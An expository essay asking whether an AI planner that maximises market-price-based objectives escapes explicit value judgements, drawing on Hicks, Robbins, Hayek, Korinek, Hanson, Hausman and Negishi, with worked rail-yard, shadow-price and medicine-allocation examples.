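# Whether deferring to market prices lets an optimiser avoid explicit value judgements

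## What does it mean to let prices decide what is valuable?

Welfare economics is the study of whether one state of affairs is better than another for the people who live in it. Welfare economists can't measure well-being directly, so they usually work with money, asking how much people would pay for a new road or how much they would want in return for putting up with an airport. The same method has been proposed for artificial intelligence. An AI system with a broad goal, such as making people better off, faces countless smaller questions about which things matter more. If it could get the answers from prices, nobody would have to write them down.

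The problem arises for any *optimiser*, whether it is an AI, a public agency or a firm. An optimiser picks the option that scores highest on a stated measure, and somebody has to choose that measure.

### A city to plan

Suppose a city hands its land-use planning to an AI system with the single instruction to make the city better off. The system must first decide what to do with a disused rail yard. A delivery company wants it for a depot. Nearby residents want a park or, failing that, quiet at night. The yard lies upwind of a school, so the depot's lorries would worsen the air the pupils breathe. The cheapest access road would cut across a corner of an old cemetery that few people still visit.

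The instruction doesn't specify how much faster deliveries must be to make up for a night of broken sleep, whether clean air for 300 pupils outweighs cheaper parcels for 50,000 households, or whether the few people who remember the dead have any claim against a road. Each of these is a *local value judgement*, a decision about how much one particular thing matters compared with another, and a real city would require thousands of them.

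Researchers who build AI planners today make value judgements in advance, when they decide how plans will be scored. In *CityPlanner*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to allocate land, add roads and place charging stations, using map data from 1,890 urban areas in China. The model drafts a plan, runs a program that checks the constraints and returns a score, and then revises the plan. It beat its rivals in eight of nine settings, but the formula for the score came with the task, and the model only had to raise the score. The judgements are easier to see in *Intelli-Planner* (2026). Its designers reward plans for services, ecology, economy and equity, and the ecological reward rises as the share of land under parks and open space approaches a target they chose.

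*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that once a system's decisions affect more than one person, getting it to do what people want becomes a problem of social choice, because people want different things and someone must combine their preferences. It also argues that the usual way of training AI models on human feedback largely sidesteps this problem.

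The price proposal replaces the hand-written score with money, so the planner should choose whatever people would pay most for. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) applies this to a whole economy in which machines do all the producing and managing. The objective is to maximise consumption weighted by market price. McAllester compares purchases to votes on what to produce, and treats the economy's response to them as a form of alignment with human values. The paper concedes that the rich have more of these votes than the poor, then sets fairness aside by assumption. Other defences of efficiency, such as the economist Robin Hanson's, do not depend on full automation.

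### What people would pay, and what they would accept

A person's *willingness to pay* for something is the most money they would give up to get it. If a nurse on night shifts would give up at most 300 dollars a year for a quiet street, the nurse's willingness to pay is 300 dollars a year. It might well be higher if the nurse earned more. *Willingness to accept* is the least money a person would take to give something up or put up with a harm. If the same nurse already lived on a quiet street, they might refuse anything under 500 dollars a year to allow lorries on it.

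Economists have two formal measures of what an improvement is worth to a person. The *compensating variation* is the most the person could pay for it without ending up worse off than before. The *equivalent variation* is the least the person would accept to go without it. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, shows that the two generally differ when relative prices change, even for one person and one improvement. So "what it is worth to the nurse" may be two different numbers.

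*Surplus* is the difference between the most people would pay for something and what it costs to provide. If a swimmer would pay up to 12 dollars for an afternoon at a pool that costs 7 dollars per visitor to run, the visit creates 5 dollars of surplus. The ticket price affects how the swimmer and the pool split that surplus, but not its size.

A *Pareto improvement* makes someone better off and nobody worse off. For example, the depot's owner might turn the loading bay away from the houses at no extra cost to anyone. Planners find few such changes. *Kaldor–Hicks efficiency* is an easier test to pass because it requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. A depot that is worth 5 million dollars to the company and its customers, and costs the neighbours 2 million in lost sleep, passes even if the neighbours receive no compensation.

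The remaining two terms describe what prices leave out. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction. For example, the lorries' fumes affect pupils who neither buy nor sell the deliveries. A *missing market* occurs when something people care about isn't traded at all. The peace of a grandparent's grave has no price because nobody sells it. The British economist Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, thought it "of enormous importance" that only some of the ways people affect one another's prosperity operate through the price system.

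### Four things a planner might maximise

"Let the market decide" can mean pursuing at least four different objectives. A planner could maximise its own profit, or the profit of whoever runs it. It could maximise the market value of output, which for a whole country is gross domestic product (GDP). It could maximise total surplus. Or it could aim at well-being itself, using money as a rough guide.

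Suppose the rail yard could become either a depot or a park with paid entry. Wages are the only running cost, and they exactly compensate the workers for the free time they give up. The planner's operator would own either project.

| Millions of dollars a year | Depot | Park with paid entry |
|---|---|---|
| What customers pay | 10 | 10 |
| The most they would have paid | 11 | 16 |
| Wages | 6 | 9 |
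| Harm to neighbours (least they would accept) | 2 | 0 |
| **Operator's profit** | **4** | **1** |
| **Market value of output** | **10** | **10** |
| **Total surplus** | **3** | **7** |

The depot ranks higher on profit, and the two are equal on output. The park ranks higher on surplus because surplus includes the 6 million dollars of enjoyment that visitors get beyond the ticket price and subtracts the noise.

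Hicks found this confusion in A. C. Pigou's *Economics of Welfare*, the standard treatment of the day. On Pigou's own theory, the quantity to maximise was the sum of consumers' surpluses. Because that sum is awkward to handle, Pigou used the real value of national output instead, which, Hicks objected, "is not the same thing at all". *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law* recounts that Paul Samuelson took the point further in 1950, arguing that society is not necessarily better off even if its new bundle of goods is worth more than the old one at the new prices.

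McAllester's objective, price times quantity summed over all goods, resembles the output objective, but the condition for optimality considers only small changes. A plan is optimal if no small feasible change adds value at current prices, or Σ pᵢ dxᵢ ≤ 0, where pᵢ is the price of good i and dxᵢ is the change in the amount that reaches consumers. For small changes this agrees with surplus, since the price of a good is roughly what the buyer of the last unit would pay. The agreement fails for large changes, such as a new park that most visitors value well above the ticket price. Profit is also consistent with the objective in McAllester's model. At an optimum one can calculate prices for intermediate goods at which every active production process breaks even and no idle one would make money, so profit-seeking firms and a central planner would have no reason to disagree. The rail yard fits this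 model less well, because the noise has no price and the depot earns 4 million dollars.

The table does not include well-being. Surplus counts every dollar equally, regardless of who would pay it, though a dollar may do far more for one person than for another. An AI that maximises surplus in order to make people better off is therefore assuming that more surplus means greater well-being, and that assumption needs its own defence.

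### Information, measurement, neutrality

People who favour prices as a guide may be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse.

The modest claim is that prices carry information about value. If flats on quiet streets rent for more than similar flats on noisy ones, the planner learns something about how much tenants value quiet without an official having to guess. This seems right, but it may not stay true. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) considers markets in which AI agents shop for people whose preferences they know only imperfectly. Some people would end up with the wrong goods, and, worse, the agents' mistakes would affect prices, which could then stop reflecting how much people want one good relative to another.

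A stronger claim is that prices measure value, so that something that sells for twice as much matters twice as much. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) named two things that price bids cannot fully express: the legal framework that orderly trade requires, and freedom from infectious disease. In a crowded city, one household's neglect can start an epidemic, so no household can simply buy its own safety.

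Robbins wanted economics to be free of value judgements, but he would not have accepted the boldest claim about prices, that using them makes a planner neutral because the residents' own choices do the ranking. "Equilibrium is just equilibrium," he wrote. A price equilibrium may satisfy demand more fully than any alternative, given who owns what, without being desirable.

To test whether following market prices is neutral, we have to find out how much information prices carry and how far they measure value. If they carried no information, following them would be arbitrary. If they carry some but do not measure value, someone must decide when to trust them and what to add, and that decision is also a value judgement.

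### How economists tried to avoid comparing people

Nineteenth-century utilitarians thought of happiness as a quantity like weight, which one could in principle measure in each person and add up. Robbins objected to adding it across people. Observers who disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another can ask A or watch what A chooses. Neither method can settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, because A and B may each insist on having more and nobody can look into both minds. In Robbins's view, economists who recommended transfers to the poor because an extra pound means less to the rich were presenting an ethical assumption as science.

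Robbins still wanted politicians to treat people as equals. Mises Wire, an outlet of the free-market Mises Institute, quotes a 1938 article in which he said that political calculations that fail to do so are, in most cases, "morally revolting". Not everyone has accepted the attack on comparing people's well-being. Ng defends such comparisons on common-sense, conceptual and practical grounds in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*.

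Still, the attack left economists with little to say about policy, since almost every policy hurts someone. The test case was Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept grain expensive. Bread became cheaper and landlords lost money. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the community's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if everybody was treated as equal in some sense, which was the assumption Robbins had ruled out. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that no comparison was necessary, because economists only had to show that the gainers could compensate the landlords in full and still be better off. He considered whether the landlords should be compensated "a political question".

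Hicks took up the idea within months. He wrote that judging an economy by many people's preferences is like taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that work on different principles. Any average of the readings needs weights, and equal weights are just one possible set. Kaldor's test seemed to avoid the need for an average, but Hicks acknowledged that it left open whether to compensate those harmed by a reform. He wrote that past reforms had mostly gone through without compensation and had left "a roll of victims", and that there could be no generally acceptable principle for deciding whether to compensate.

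This division of labour is workable for an adviser. The economist reports that the gainers could compensate the losers, and Parliament decides whether they should. An AI that allocates land has nobody to leave that decision to unless its designers arrange it, yet once the depot opens, the neighbours will either have been compensated or not.

Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test also has a logical flaw, because a change and its reversal can both pass it. This can happen when the change raises the total of one good and lowers the total of another. In each direction, the person who gains could give the person who loses enough goods to compensate them. A planner that strictly followed the test might replace a park with a depot, then replace the depot with a park, and count both changes as improvements.

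Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, rejects the hope that economics can be kept separate from ethics. No "ought" follows from purely factual premises, but an economist can still use normative premises alongside factual ones, and often has to. If a politician asks only for a better way to levy taxes while keeping the budget balanced, the economist has to construct from scratch the social preference to maximise, and Mongin holds that this involves value judgements. "Make the city better off" is a similar request.

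### Korinek on prices and AI

Eighty years after Kaldor's note, the economist Korinek (2019) extended the dispute to AI in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Korinek considers prices useful as information because they reflect scarcity and combine the decisions of everyone who buys and sells, including ethical decisions. If enough shoppers demand eggs from humanely raised hens, for example, the market will supply them. Prices work less well as a measure of value, since they give "some hints" but omit whatever nobody trades and whatever sellers manage to hide from buyers.

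Korinek's opening example is job losses. A job also provides companionship, structure, status and a sense of belonging, which a worker who loses it cannot buy back separately. The wage does not include what the loss does to the worker's family and town either. These harms are missing from the narrow view that wages show what the old work was worth and that a firm that automates frees its workers for something more useful.

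Economists sometimes reply that they can advise on efficiency and leave distribution to politics. Korinek accepts this separation in only two cases. In the first, governments compensate the losers without distorting anyone's incentives, which real taxes do not manage. In the second, society cares only about total income, not who gets it, which most people would find close to unethical. Korinek also argues that if machines could do all work for less than it costs to keep a human alive, a society guided by economic value alone would have reason to phase humans out. McAllester's objective avoids that particular result because it counts only what human consumers buy.

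*Aligned with Whom?*, a later paper by Korinek and Balwit, distinguishes direct from social goals for AI systems. The difference matters in lending. An AI that screens loan applicants for profit can pick up patterns left by past discrimination, and can infer an applicant's ethnicity even if nobody supplies it. Its programmers can forbid it to discriminate, but Korinek points out that they then assign a numerical value to non-discrimination, explicitly or implicitly. Once the cost of forbidding discrimination is visible in dollars, decision makers may be tempted to give it more weight than the ethical value, which is harder to quantify.

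The standard remedies for externalities depend on the same choice. Taxes, caps and tradable permits can bring a harm into the price system, but according to Korinek, they first require a political decision about how much the harm counts. The city's planner could go back to relying on prices if there were a charge on lorry noise, but the council would first have to decide what a night's sleep is worth.

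## Which value questions can prices settle?

Korinek's objections concern what prices leave out. The case for deferring to prices is much stronger for goods that people buy and sell, and its best-known version is in Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945).

### Hayek and the price of tin

The economist Hayek was arguing against central planning. He granted that a mind with all the relevant information, a given set of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means could work out the best use of resources by logic alone. No such mind exists, because the knowledge is scattered among many people and much of it is local and short-lived. A shipper, for example, makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. A central office can't get this kind of knowledge from statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location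 and quality.

Hayek used tin as an example. Suppose a new use for tin appears somewhere, or a source of supply disappears. Either way the price rises and people who use tin buy less of it. Some switch to substitutes, which then become scarcer too, and the effect spreads through the economy. Hardly anyone needs to know what happened. Each user compares the new price with what tin is worth in their own work, so nobody has to rank the uses of tin and decide that food cans matter more than solder. Hayek called this a "marvel", though he thought the adjustments were probably never perfect and that the system worked less well when prices were rigid.

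If this is right, a planner that defers to prices avoids many local value judgements. People who know their own circumstances make those judgements instead, usually without noticing.

Hayek's argument applies less clearly to an AI planner that can read every shipping record and warehouse sensor. He considered a "single controlling mind" that had all the data for a small economy, and concluded that it would still need to give each scarce resource a number reflecting its importance to the whole plan, or rework the entire plan after every small change. So a capable AI would still need prices, which it would calculate itself. But Hayek also described the economic problem as one of serving people's ends, "whose relative importance only these individuals know". With good enough sensors a planner could find the half-empty steamers, but it could learn how much a nurse minds lorries at three in the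 morning only from what the nurse says or does. Better data therefore weakens Hayek's argument about means more than his argument about ends.

### How a planner would calculate its own prices

Suppose the city's planner has 600 hours of council labour a week to divide between cleaning streets and tending public gardens. A street takes 2 hours and a garden takes 5. The planner scores each plan by

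W = 40 ln s + 20 ln g,

where s is the number of streets and g the number of gardens. The logarithm, ln, makes each extra street or garden add less than the one before. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization*, a textbook appendix, uses a score of the same form to introduce the standard method of solution. The method adds the unused part of the resource to the score, multiplied by an unknown number λ called the *Lagrange multiplier*:

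L = 40 ln s + 20 ln g + λ(600 − 2s − 5g).

At the best plan, a tiny change in s or g does not change L, so 40/s = 2λ and 20/g = 5λ. With the limit 2s + 5g = 600, these equations give λ = 0.1, s = 200 streets and g = 40 gardens.

The multiplier is the *shadow price* of labour, a calculated value that stands in for a market price. It equals the rate at which the best attainable score rises as the labour limit loosens. The online tutorial *Optimization with an equality constraint* checks this general result on small examples. In this case, one more hour of labour is worth about 0.1 points. One more street takes 2 hours and adds about 0.2 points, and one more garden takes 5 hours and adds about 0.5. Each gain matches the value of the labour at the shadow price.

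This lets the council delegate decisions. If a foreman wants ten hours to mend benches, and the benches would add 0.8 points, the request should be refused because ten hours are worth 1.0 points elsewhere. The foreman doesn't need to know anything about streets or gardens. However, the shadow price is only reliable for small changes. At 0.1 points an hour, losing 300 hours should reduce the total by 30 points, but the actual reduction would be nearly 42 because the council would have to give up increasingly valuable work.

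If the city cares more about gardens and the two weights are swapped, so that W = 20 ln s + 40 ln g, the best plan changes to 100 streets and 80 gardens, but the shadow prices stay the same. An hour is still worth 0.1 points, a street 0.2 and a garden 0.5, because in this example the labour that each job needs fixes the prices. Someone who saw only the prices could not tell which weights the city used. With several scarce resources, the weights would usually affect the prices too, but somebody would still have to supply the weights before anyone could calculate anything. A score that adds up different people's well-being also contains weights on the people. In a market, shoppers supply the equivalent of the weights on goods by deciding how much to buy. Deferring to the market therefore means deferring to those purchases, and a list of prices is not enough.

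Resources far from any consumer get their shadow prices one step at a time. Suppose that an extra kilo of flour lets a baker make 1.5 more loaves, and that a loaf is worth 2 dollars to the person who eats it. The flour is then worth 3 dollars. If an extra kilo of wheat yields 0.8 kilos of flour, the wheat is worth 2.40. In general,

price of an input = its direct value to consumers + Σ (extra output per unit of input × price of that output),

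where the sum runs over everything made with the input. The miller needs to know the price of flour but can ignore bread. Programmers use the same rule from calculus to train neural networks. In *backpropagation*, they start from the network's final score and work backwards to find how much each internal number affects it. The essay *A market is a neural network* draws the comparison informally, with money flowing back from consumers to firms and then to the firms' suppliers.

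The calculation has to start from a given value, here the 2 dollars that the loaf is worth to the eater. In the mathematics, that number comes from a utility function, which gives each consumer a score for what they consume. The calculation doesn't produce or check this function, so if the eater overvalues the bread because of a false health claim on the wrapper, the mistake raises the value of flour and wheat too.

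### What competitive markets guarantee

Unlike shadow prices, which assume a planner with a score to maximise, the *first welfare theorem* concerns an economy in which nobody has such a score. Quint (2014), in *Some Beautiful Theorems with Beautiful Proofs*, sets up an economy of consumers who own goods and shares in firms. Each consumer buys the best bundle they can afford, each firm maximises profit, and supply equals demand for every good. Everybody takes prices as given, which is reasonable if each is small relative to the market. The last assumption is that some slight change to what a consumer consumes would always make them better off. Under these conditions the outcome is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no Pareto improvement is possible.

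The proof is short. Suppose some feasible alternative were a Pareto improvement, and that Bob preferred it. Bob did not choose his part of it, so he could not have afforded it, and it must cost more at market prices than what he bought. Everyone else's part must cost at least as much as what they bought, or they could have traded up. The alternative as a whole therefore costs more than the actual outcome. But both start from the same stock of goods, so the difference has to come from production:

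Σ p·y′ > Σ p·y*,

where p is the list of prices, y* is what each firm actually produced net of its inputs, and y′ is what it would produce under the alternative. At least one firm could then have made a larger profit than it did, which contradicts the assumption that every firm was maximising profit.

The proof never compares Bob's gain with anyone else's loss, so the theorem appeals to anyone who shares Robbins's doubts about such comparisons. This also limits what the theorem can establish. *Advanced Microeconomics* (2025), a set of university lecture slides, describes efficiency as a minimal requirement that resources not go to waste. An economy can meet that requirement even if one person owns nearly everything.

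The theorem also requires every relevant good to have a market with publicly known prices, and the lecture slides list public goods, externalities, market power and unequal information as ways for it to fail. The rail yard case fails these conditions because fumes reach the school. There may also be no equilibrium. In one of Quint's examples, one person wants two goods only in equal amounts, and the other wants as much as possible of just one of them, no matter which. They each start with one unit of both goods. At any positive prices, the first person won't trade but the second wants to, so no prices can balance supply and demand.

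### Hanson's deals

Real policies rarely meet the theorem's conditions, and most of them hurt somebody. The economist Robin Hanson's *Efficient Isn’t Moral* allows for this by defending economic efficiency as a tool for finding win-win deals that "tend to" get everyone more of what they want. Hanson argues that efficiency is poorly suited to achieving moral outcomes unless people happen to want them, and he considers it a serious confusion to expect otherwise.

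Hanson later added the words "tend to", which are an important qualification. Caplan (2010), another economist, objected to the original wording, writing that efficiency helps people who want the efficient outcome but also hurts people who don't. Hanson usually answers that gains and losses tend to cancel out over many decisions. Caplan accepts that some do, but not that everyone ends up better off, or even has good reason to expect to before the reforms begin.

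The disagreement depends on whether the same people keep losing. Twenty projects might each give 60% of households 100 dollars and cost the rest 50. If chance decides afresh each time who loses, a household can expect to gain 800 dollars overall, and fewer than one in a hundred will end up behind. But if the projects are all depots, and the losers are always the households beside the rail line, those households lose 1,000 dollars each. The total surplus is the same in both cases. Hanson's argument works well when chance spreads the losses and badly when they keep falling on the same households, so a planner needs to know which case applies.

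Hanson's *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy* develops the view further. People with different aims negotiate over policy, and they can all use an adviser who points out options that would give everyone more of what they want. Once no such options remain, any further change benefits some people at others' expense, and Hanson accepts that choosing among these changes is partly a zero-sum contest. He also contrasts his view with preference utilitarianism, which holds that it is morally right to give everyone more of what they want, because he makes no such moral claim.

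Even Robin Hanson's proposal for government by markets, *futarchy*, leaves the choice of values to politics. The polity picks an explicit measure of the outcomes it prefers, and betting markets then show which policies would raise it. An AI could take over the task of identifying those policies without settling which outcomes to prefer.

### Asking people what a better answer is worth

Developers of language models have a version of the planner's problem. They usually show annotators two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more answers like the winners. Whitfill and Slocum (*Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, 2025) argue that this is the wrong kind of data because a ranking does not record how much better the winner is.

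In their example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another improves the style on two others. The second model wins two to one on rankings. But if the medical fix is worth 100 and each style improvement is worth 0.2, the first model is far better.

Whitfill and Slocum turn this into an impossibility proof. They consider two models that differ on only two prompts, with each model better on one, and two possible sets of preferences that rank the answers to each prompt the same way but differ on which prompt matters more. Any training method that uses only rankings must pick the same model in both cases, so it picks the wrong model in one of them, however many annotators rank however many answers.

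Developers often try to infer how strongly people prefer an answer from how often they choose it. Whitfill and Slocum point out that almost everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and the same is true of dangerous medical advice, so people would choose the better answer about equally often in both cases. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers.

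Whitfill and Slocum instead ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five annotators did this for more than 25,000 pairs of answers and reported that it took 6 to 10% longer than ranking alone. Whitfill and Slocum then compared a standard ranking-based training method with a version that fits the stated amounts.

In the most direct test, annotators judged individual answers and then chose between two whole models that differed on three prompts. The payment-based method identified the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for rankings. In the 48 cases where the two methods gave different results, the payment-based method was right 92% of the time and rankings 33%.

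The results were less dramatic when they trained a small chatbot on the human data. The model trained on payments favoured the better answer 51.6% of the time, and the one trained on rankings 51.1%. The gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8% when they weighted each case by what annotators would pay. That test judges the payment method by its own standard, but the payment-based model still led, 49% to 46%, when another language model rated the importance of each case. The payment-based model did worse on cases that were only about style, as one would expect if training had focused on the more important errors.

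This is good evidence that money can carry information that rankings lose, but it doesn't show that money can settle whose preferences should prevail. The annotators stated amounts but did not pay them. The proof that the method works assumes that a dollar is worth the same to an annotator however many they have already spent. Whitfill and Slocum also say that they are trying to satisfy only the model developer's preference, not to combine the preferences of different people. They divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation to put everyone on a common scale. This is harmless if all five annotators are imperfect guides to what the developer wants. If they are people with interests of their own, it is a value judgement, because it gives someone who cares intensely about the answers the same influence as someone who barely minds.

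### Three kinds of value question

Prices are a good guide to only some of the questions in the examples so far. It helps to separate trade-offs within one person's budget, trade-offs between people, and questions about what counts at all.

Prices do best with trade-offs within one person's budget. Someone who spends carefully buys more of each good until the last dollar spent on it adds as much well-being as the last dollar spent on anything else. If MU is the well-being that one more unit of a good would add, then for any two goods a and b,

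MU(a)/p(a) = MU(b)/p(b) = μ,

where μ is the person's *marginal utility of money*, or how much one more dollar would add to their well-being. It follows that MU(a)/MU(b) = p(a)/p(b). The unknown μ has dropped out. If the nurse pays an extra 25 dollars a month for a quiet flat and refuses to pay the same for a balcony, the planner learns that quiet matters more to the nurse. It doesn't have to know how rich the nurse is, or what a dollar means to them.

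μ does not drop out when we compare different people. Suppose the nurse would pay at most 300 dollars a year for quiet streets, and a household across town would pay at most 400 for faster deliveries. The larger sum represents the larger gain in well-being only if a dollar means about as much to both, and we can't tell that from the two figures. The tin market has the same problem. Some users gave up tin because they had good substitutes, and others because they could not afford it, but the price rises by the same amount in either case. Hayek's account explains how the tin reaches whoever will pay most for it, but a planner needs a further argument to conclude that it does the most good there.

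What counts has to be decided before any bidding. The pupils near the rail yard have no money of their own, so harm to their lungs affects prices only through what their parents and the school will pay. The dead in the cemetery cannot bid. Hanson would still count it as a benefit to do what a dead person would have wanted. He would include as many kinds of beings as possible, including animals, robots, racists and people who may never exist. He expects other people's offence at racists to count too, and if there is enough of it, the deals will give racists little of what they want.

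Adam Ozimek, whom Hanson was answering, thought this led to absurd results. He argued that if the wants of people who don't exist count, society's first priority should be to bring as many of them as possible into existence. A reader of Hanson's post objected that the dead have no wants and cannot take part in deals, so their past wishes matter only if the living share them. No price could settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whose bids should count. Hanson's inclusive answer may be right, but he has to argue for it on other grounds.

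### When people want what is bad for them

Even within one person's budget, prices guide a planner to well-being only if people buy what is good for them. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, think it obvious that people sometimes don't, because they act on false beliefs and care about things other than themselves. Hausman and McPherson conclude that well-being can't simply consist in getting what one prefers. But they still defend using preferences in economics, arguing that preferences are evidence of well-being when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well.

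Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, breaks Hausman's later version of this view into three conditions. People must have true beliefs about their options, they must be competent to judge what is good for them, and their choices must aim at their own well-being. Hersch's example is a drink laced with arsenic. Someone may drink it because they don't know about the arsenic, or because they do know and want to convince the authorities that the water supply is poisoned. Neither choice is evidence that arsenic is good for the drinker.

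Ignorance is the easiest of these problems to fix. Suppose two similar flats rent for the same amount, even though one is downwind of the depot, because the tenants haven't been told about the fumes. A planner that relied on those rents would value clean air at nothing. It can publish its measurements and wait for the rents to change. Tenants already want to be healthy, so the correction relies on their aims rather than the planner's.

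Errors of judgement are harder to identify. Suppose someone pays 40 dollars for phone insurance that returns 8 dollars on average. They may have misjudged the odds, or they may think not having to worry is worth the other 32 dollars. The purchase looks the same either way, so the planner can't call it a mistake without a view about how much a reasonable person would pay for peace of mind.

With addiction, one person's payments can contradict each other. A smoker buys a packet every day and also pays 200 dollars for a course on giving up. Both sums are willingness to pay, and the planner has to decide which to believe. Leaving it to the market is risky here, as *A market is a neural network* argues. Since the Industrial Revolution, markets have supplied food and clothing and also opium, tobacco and sugar. Firms keep trying new products and expand the ones that sell, so they will tend to find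 whatever people cannot stop buying. (A planner that changes people's tastes itself is a further problem.)

Generosity can also make what people pay for a poor guide to their own well-being, even when they aren't making a mistake. Hersch describes a mildly hungry person who gives a sandwich to a famished stranger. Similarly, the nurse might give 50 dollars to protect a cemetery they will never visit. A planner who follows Hanson would count the 50 dollars in full, because efficiency is about what people want, and many people want things they will never experience. For a planner who aims at the nurse's own well-being, the 50 dollars is poor evidence of how much the nurse would benefit. The two planners could build different roads from the same data, and the data cannot show which goal is right.

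One response is to satisfy the preferences people would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly, instead of their actual preferences. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports a philosophical version, on which satisfying informed preferences is what well-being consists in, and the preferences are not merely evidence of it. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists who try to reconstruct such preferences in practice. The method assumes that everyone has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, which psychological errors keep from acting. There may be no such agent. A smoker may want both to smoke and to give up, and have no settled preference for the planner to find.

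In *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, Hausman (2012) argues that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are poor evidence of welfare. The planner then has to judge which preferences are good evidence, and Hausman accepts that an economist cannot do this without "some notion of what is good for people". He thinks platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment contributes to well-being and illness diminishes it, so nobody has to wait for philosophers to agree on a theory.

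Platitudes seem enough for arsenic, and probably for tobacco. Hersch worries that the cases they cover are ones in which nobody needed to consult preferences anyway. In unclear cases, such as whether to require health insurance, policy-makers have to assume that people judge as well as they do in clear ones. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also finds the evidential defence incomplete.

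Hersch has a second objection, which applies even if people judge well. Platitudes can also support other measures of well-being, such as surveys of life satisfaction, life expectancy or the amount of green space in a city. Suppose that rents near the depot fall by only 2%, while residents' reported life satisfaction falls sharply. The noise would seem a minor nuisance judging by the rents, but a serious harm judging by the survey. On Hersch's reading, Hausman's account gives the planner no more reason to rely on the rents than on the survey.

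## Whose preferences weigh most when value is measured in money?

A planner that decides by bids will favour a household that offers 400 dollars over a nurse who offers 300, even if the nurse would benefit more. If the planner's goal is to make people better off, it is giving some people's well-being more weight than others'. A theorem from 1960 shows what the weights are.

### The sum that a market maximises

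*Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Negishi, 1960) proves that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, where each person's weight is one divided by their marginal utility of money. The less another dollar would do for you, the larger your weight.

To see why, suppose people trade a fixed stock of goods. (Negishi also includes firms, which adds notation but doesn't change the idea.) Let xᵢⱼ be the amount of good j that person i ends up with, pⱼ its price, and μᵢ that person's marginal utility of money. A careful shopper buys each good until one more unit would add exactly as much well-being as the money it costs:

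∂uᵢ/∂xᵢⱼ = μᵢ pⱼ.

The left-hand side is the well-being that one more unit would add. Dividing both sides by μᵢ gives

(1/μᵢ) × ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢⱼ = pⱼ.

Everyone faces the same prices, so once we multiply each person's utility by 1/μᵢ, where μᵢ is the extra utility person i gets from one more unit of money, another loaf of bread adds the same amount whoever eats it.

Now suppose a planner has the same stock of goods and wants to maximise

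W = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

where each α is the weight on one person. The Lagrange method gives every good a shadow price λⱼ, and at the best plan

αᵢ × ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢⱼ = λⱼ.

This is the shoppers' condition again, with αᵢ = 1/μᵢ and λⱼ = pⱼ. Negishi assumes, roughly, that extra units of a good never add more well-being than earlier ones did. Any plan that meets the condition and uses up the stock is then a best plan. The market's allocation does both, so it maximises W with the weights 1/μᵢ.

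Negishi worked in the opposite direction to prove that an equilibrium exists. For any set of weights, some plan maximises W. At that plan's shadow prices, supply and demand balance and every firm maximises profit. Only the household budgets may not balance, because someone with a large weight may receive goods that cost more than what they own is worth. Negishi therefore defines a rule that lowers the weights of people who overspend and raises the weights of people with money left over, and proves that some set of weights needs no adjustment. These are the market's weights. They depend on who owns what, because they make each person's goods cost exactly what that person can afford.

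With logarithmic utility, the link to wealth is especially simple. Suppose everyone has the utility function

uᵢ = a₁ ln xᵢ₁ + a₂ ln xᵢ₂ + …,

where the a's add up to 1. A person with wealth wᵢ then spends the fraction aⱼ of it on good j, whatever the price, and gets xᵢⱼ = aⱼwᵢ/pⱼ. One more unit of the good adds aⱼ/xᵢⱼ, which equals pⱼ/wᵢ. Comparing this with the shopper's condition gives μᵢ = 1/wᵢ. The weight 1/μᵢ is therefore wᵢ, the person's wealth.

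### A hundred doses of medicine

Two patients have the same illness and the same tastes, but one has 90 units of wealth and the other has 10. A seller has 100 doses of a medicine they both want. Each patient's utility is half the logarithm of their doses plus half the logarithm of everything else they buy, so each spends half their wealth on medicine. Together they spend 50 on the 100 doses, so the price is 0.50 a dose. The richer patient gets 90 doses and the poorer patient gets 10.

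A planner would reach the same split by maximising 90 ln m₁ + 10 ln m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the two patients' doses and add up to 100. The maximum is where 90/m₁ = 10/m₂, so the first patient gets 90 doses and the second gets 10. With equal weights, the condition is 1/m₁ = 1/m₂, and each patient gets 50.

Suppose a hospital moved 40 doses from the richer patient to the poorer one and changed nothing else. The poorer patient would gain 0.80 units of utility and the richer one would lose 0.29. If both patients' utility is weighted equally, the change is clearly an improvement. With the market's weights, the gain counts for 8 and the loss for 26, so the change looks like a serious mistake.

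A planner would not see any of this in the patients' bids. At the market split, both would pay exactly 0.50 for one more dose, so moving a dose from one to the other would gain nothing in money. But another dose would add nine times as much to the poorer patient's well-being as to the richer patient's.

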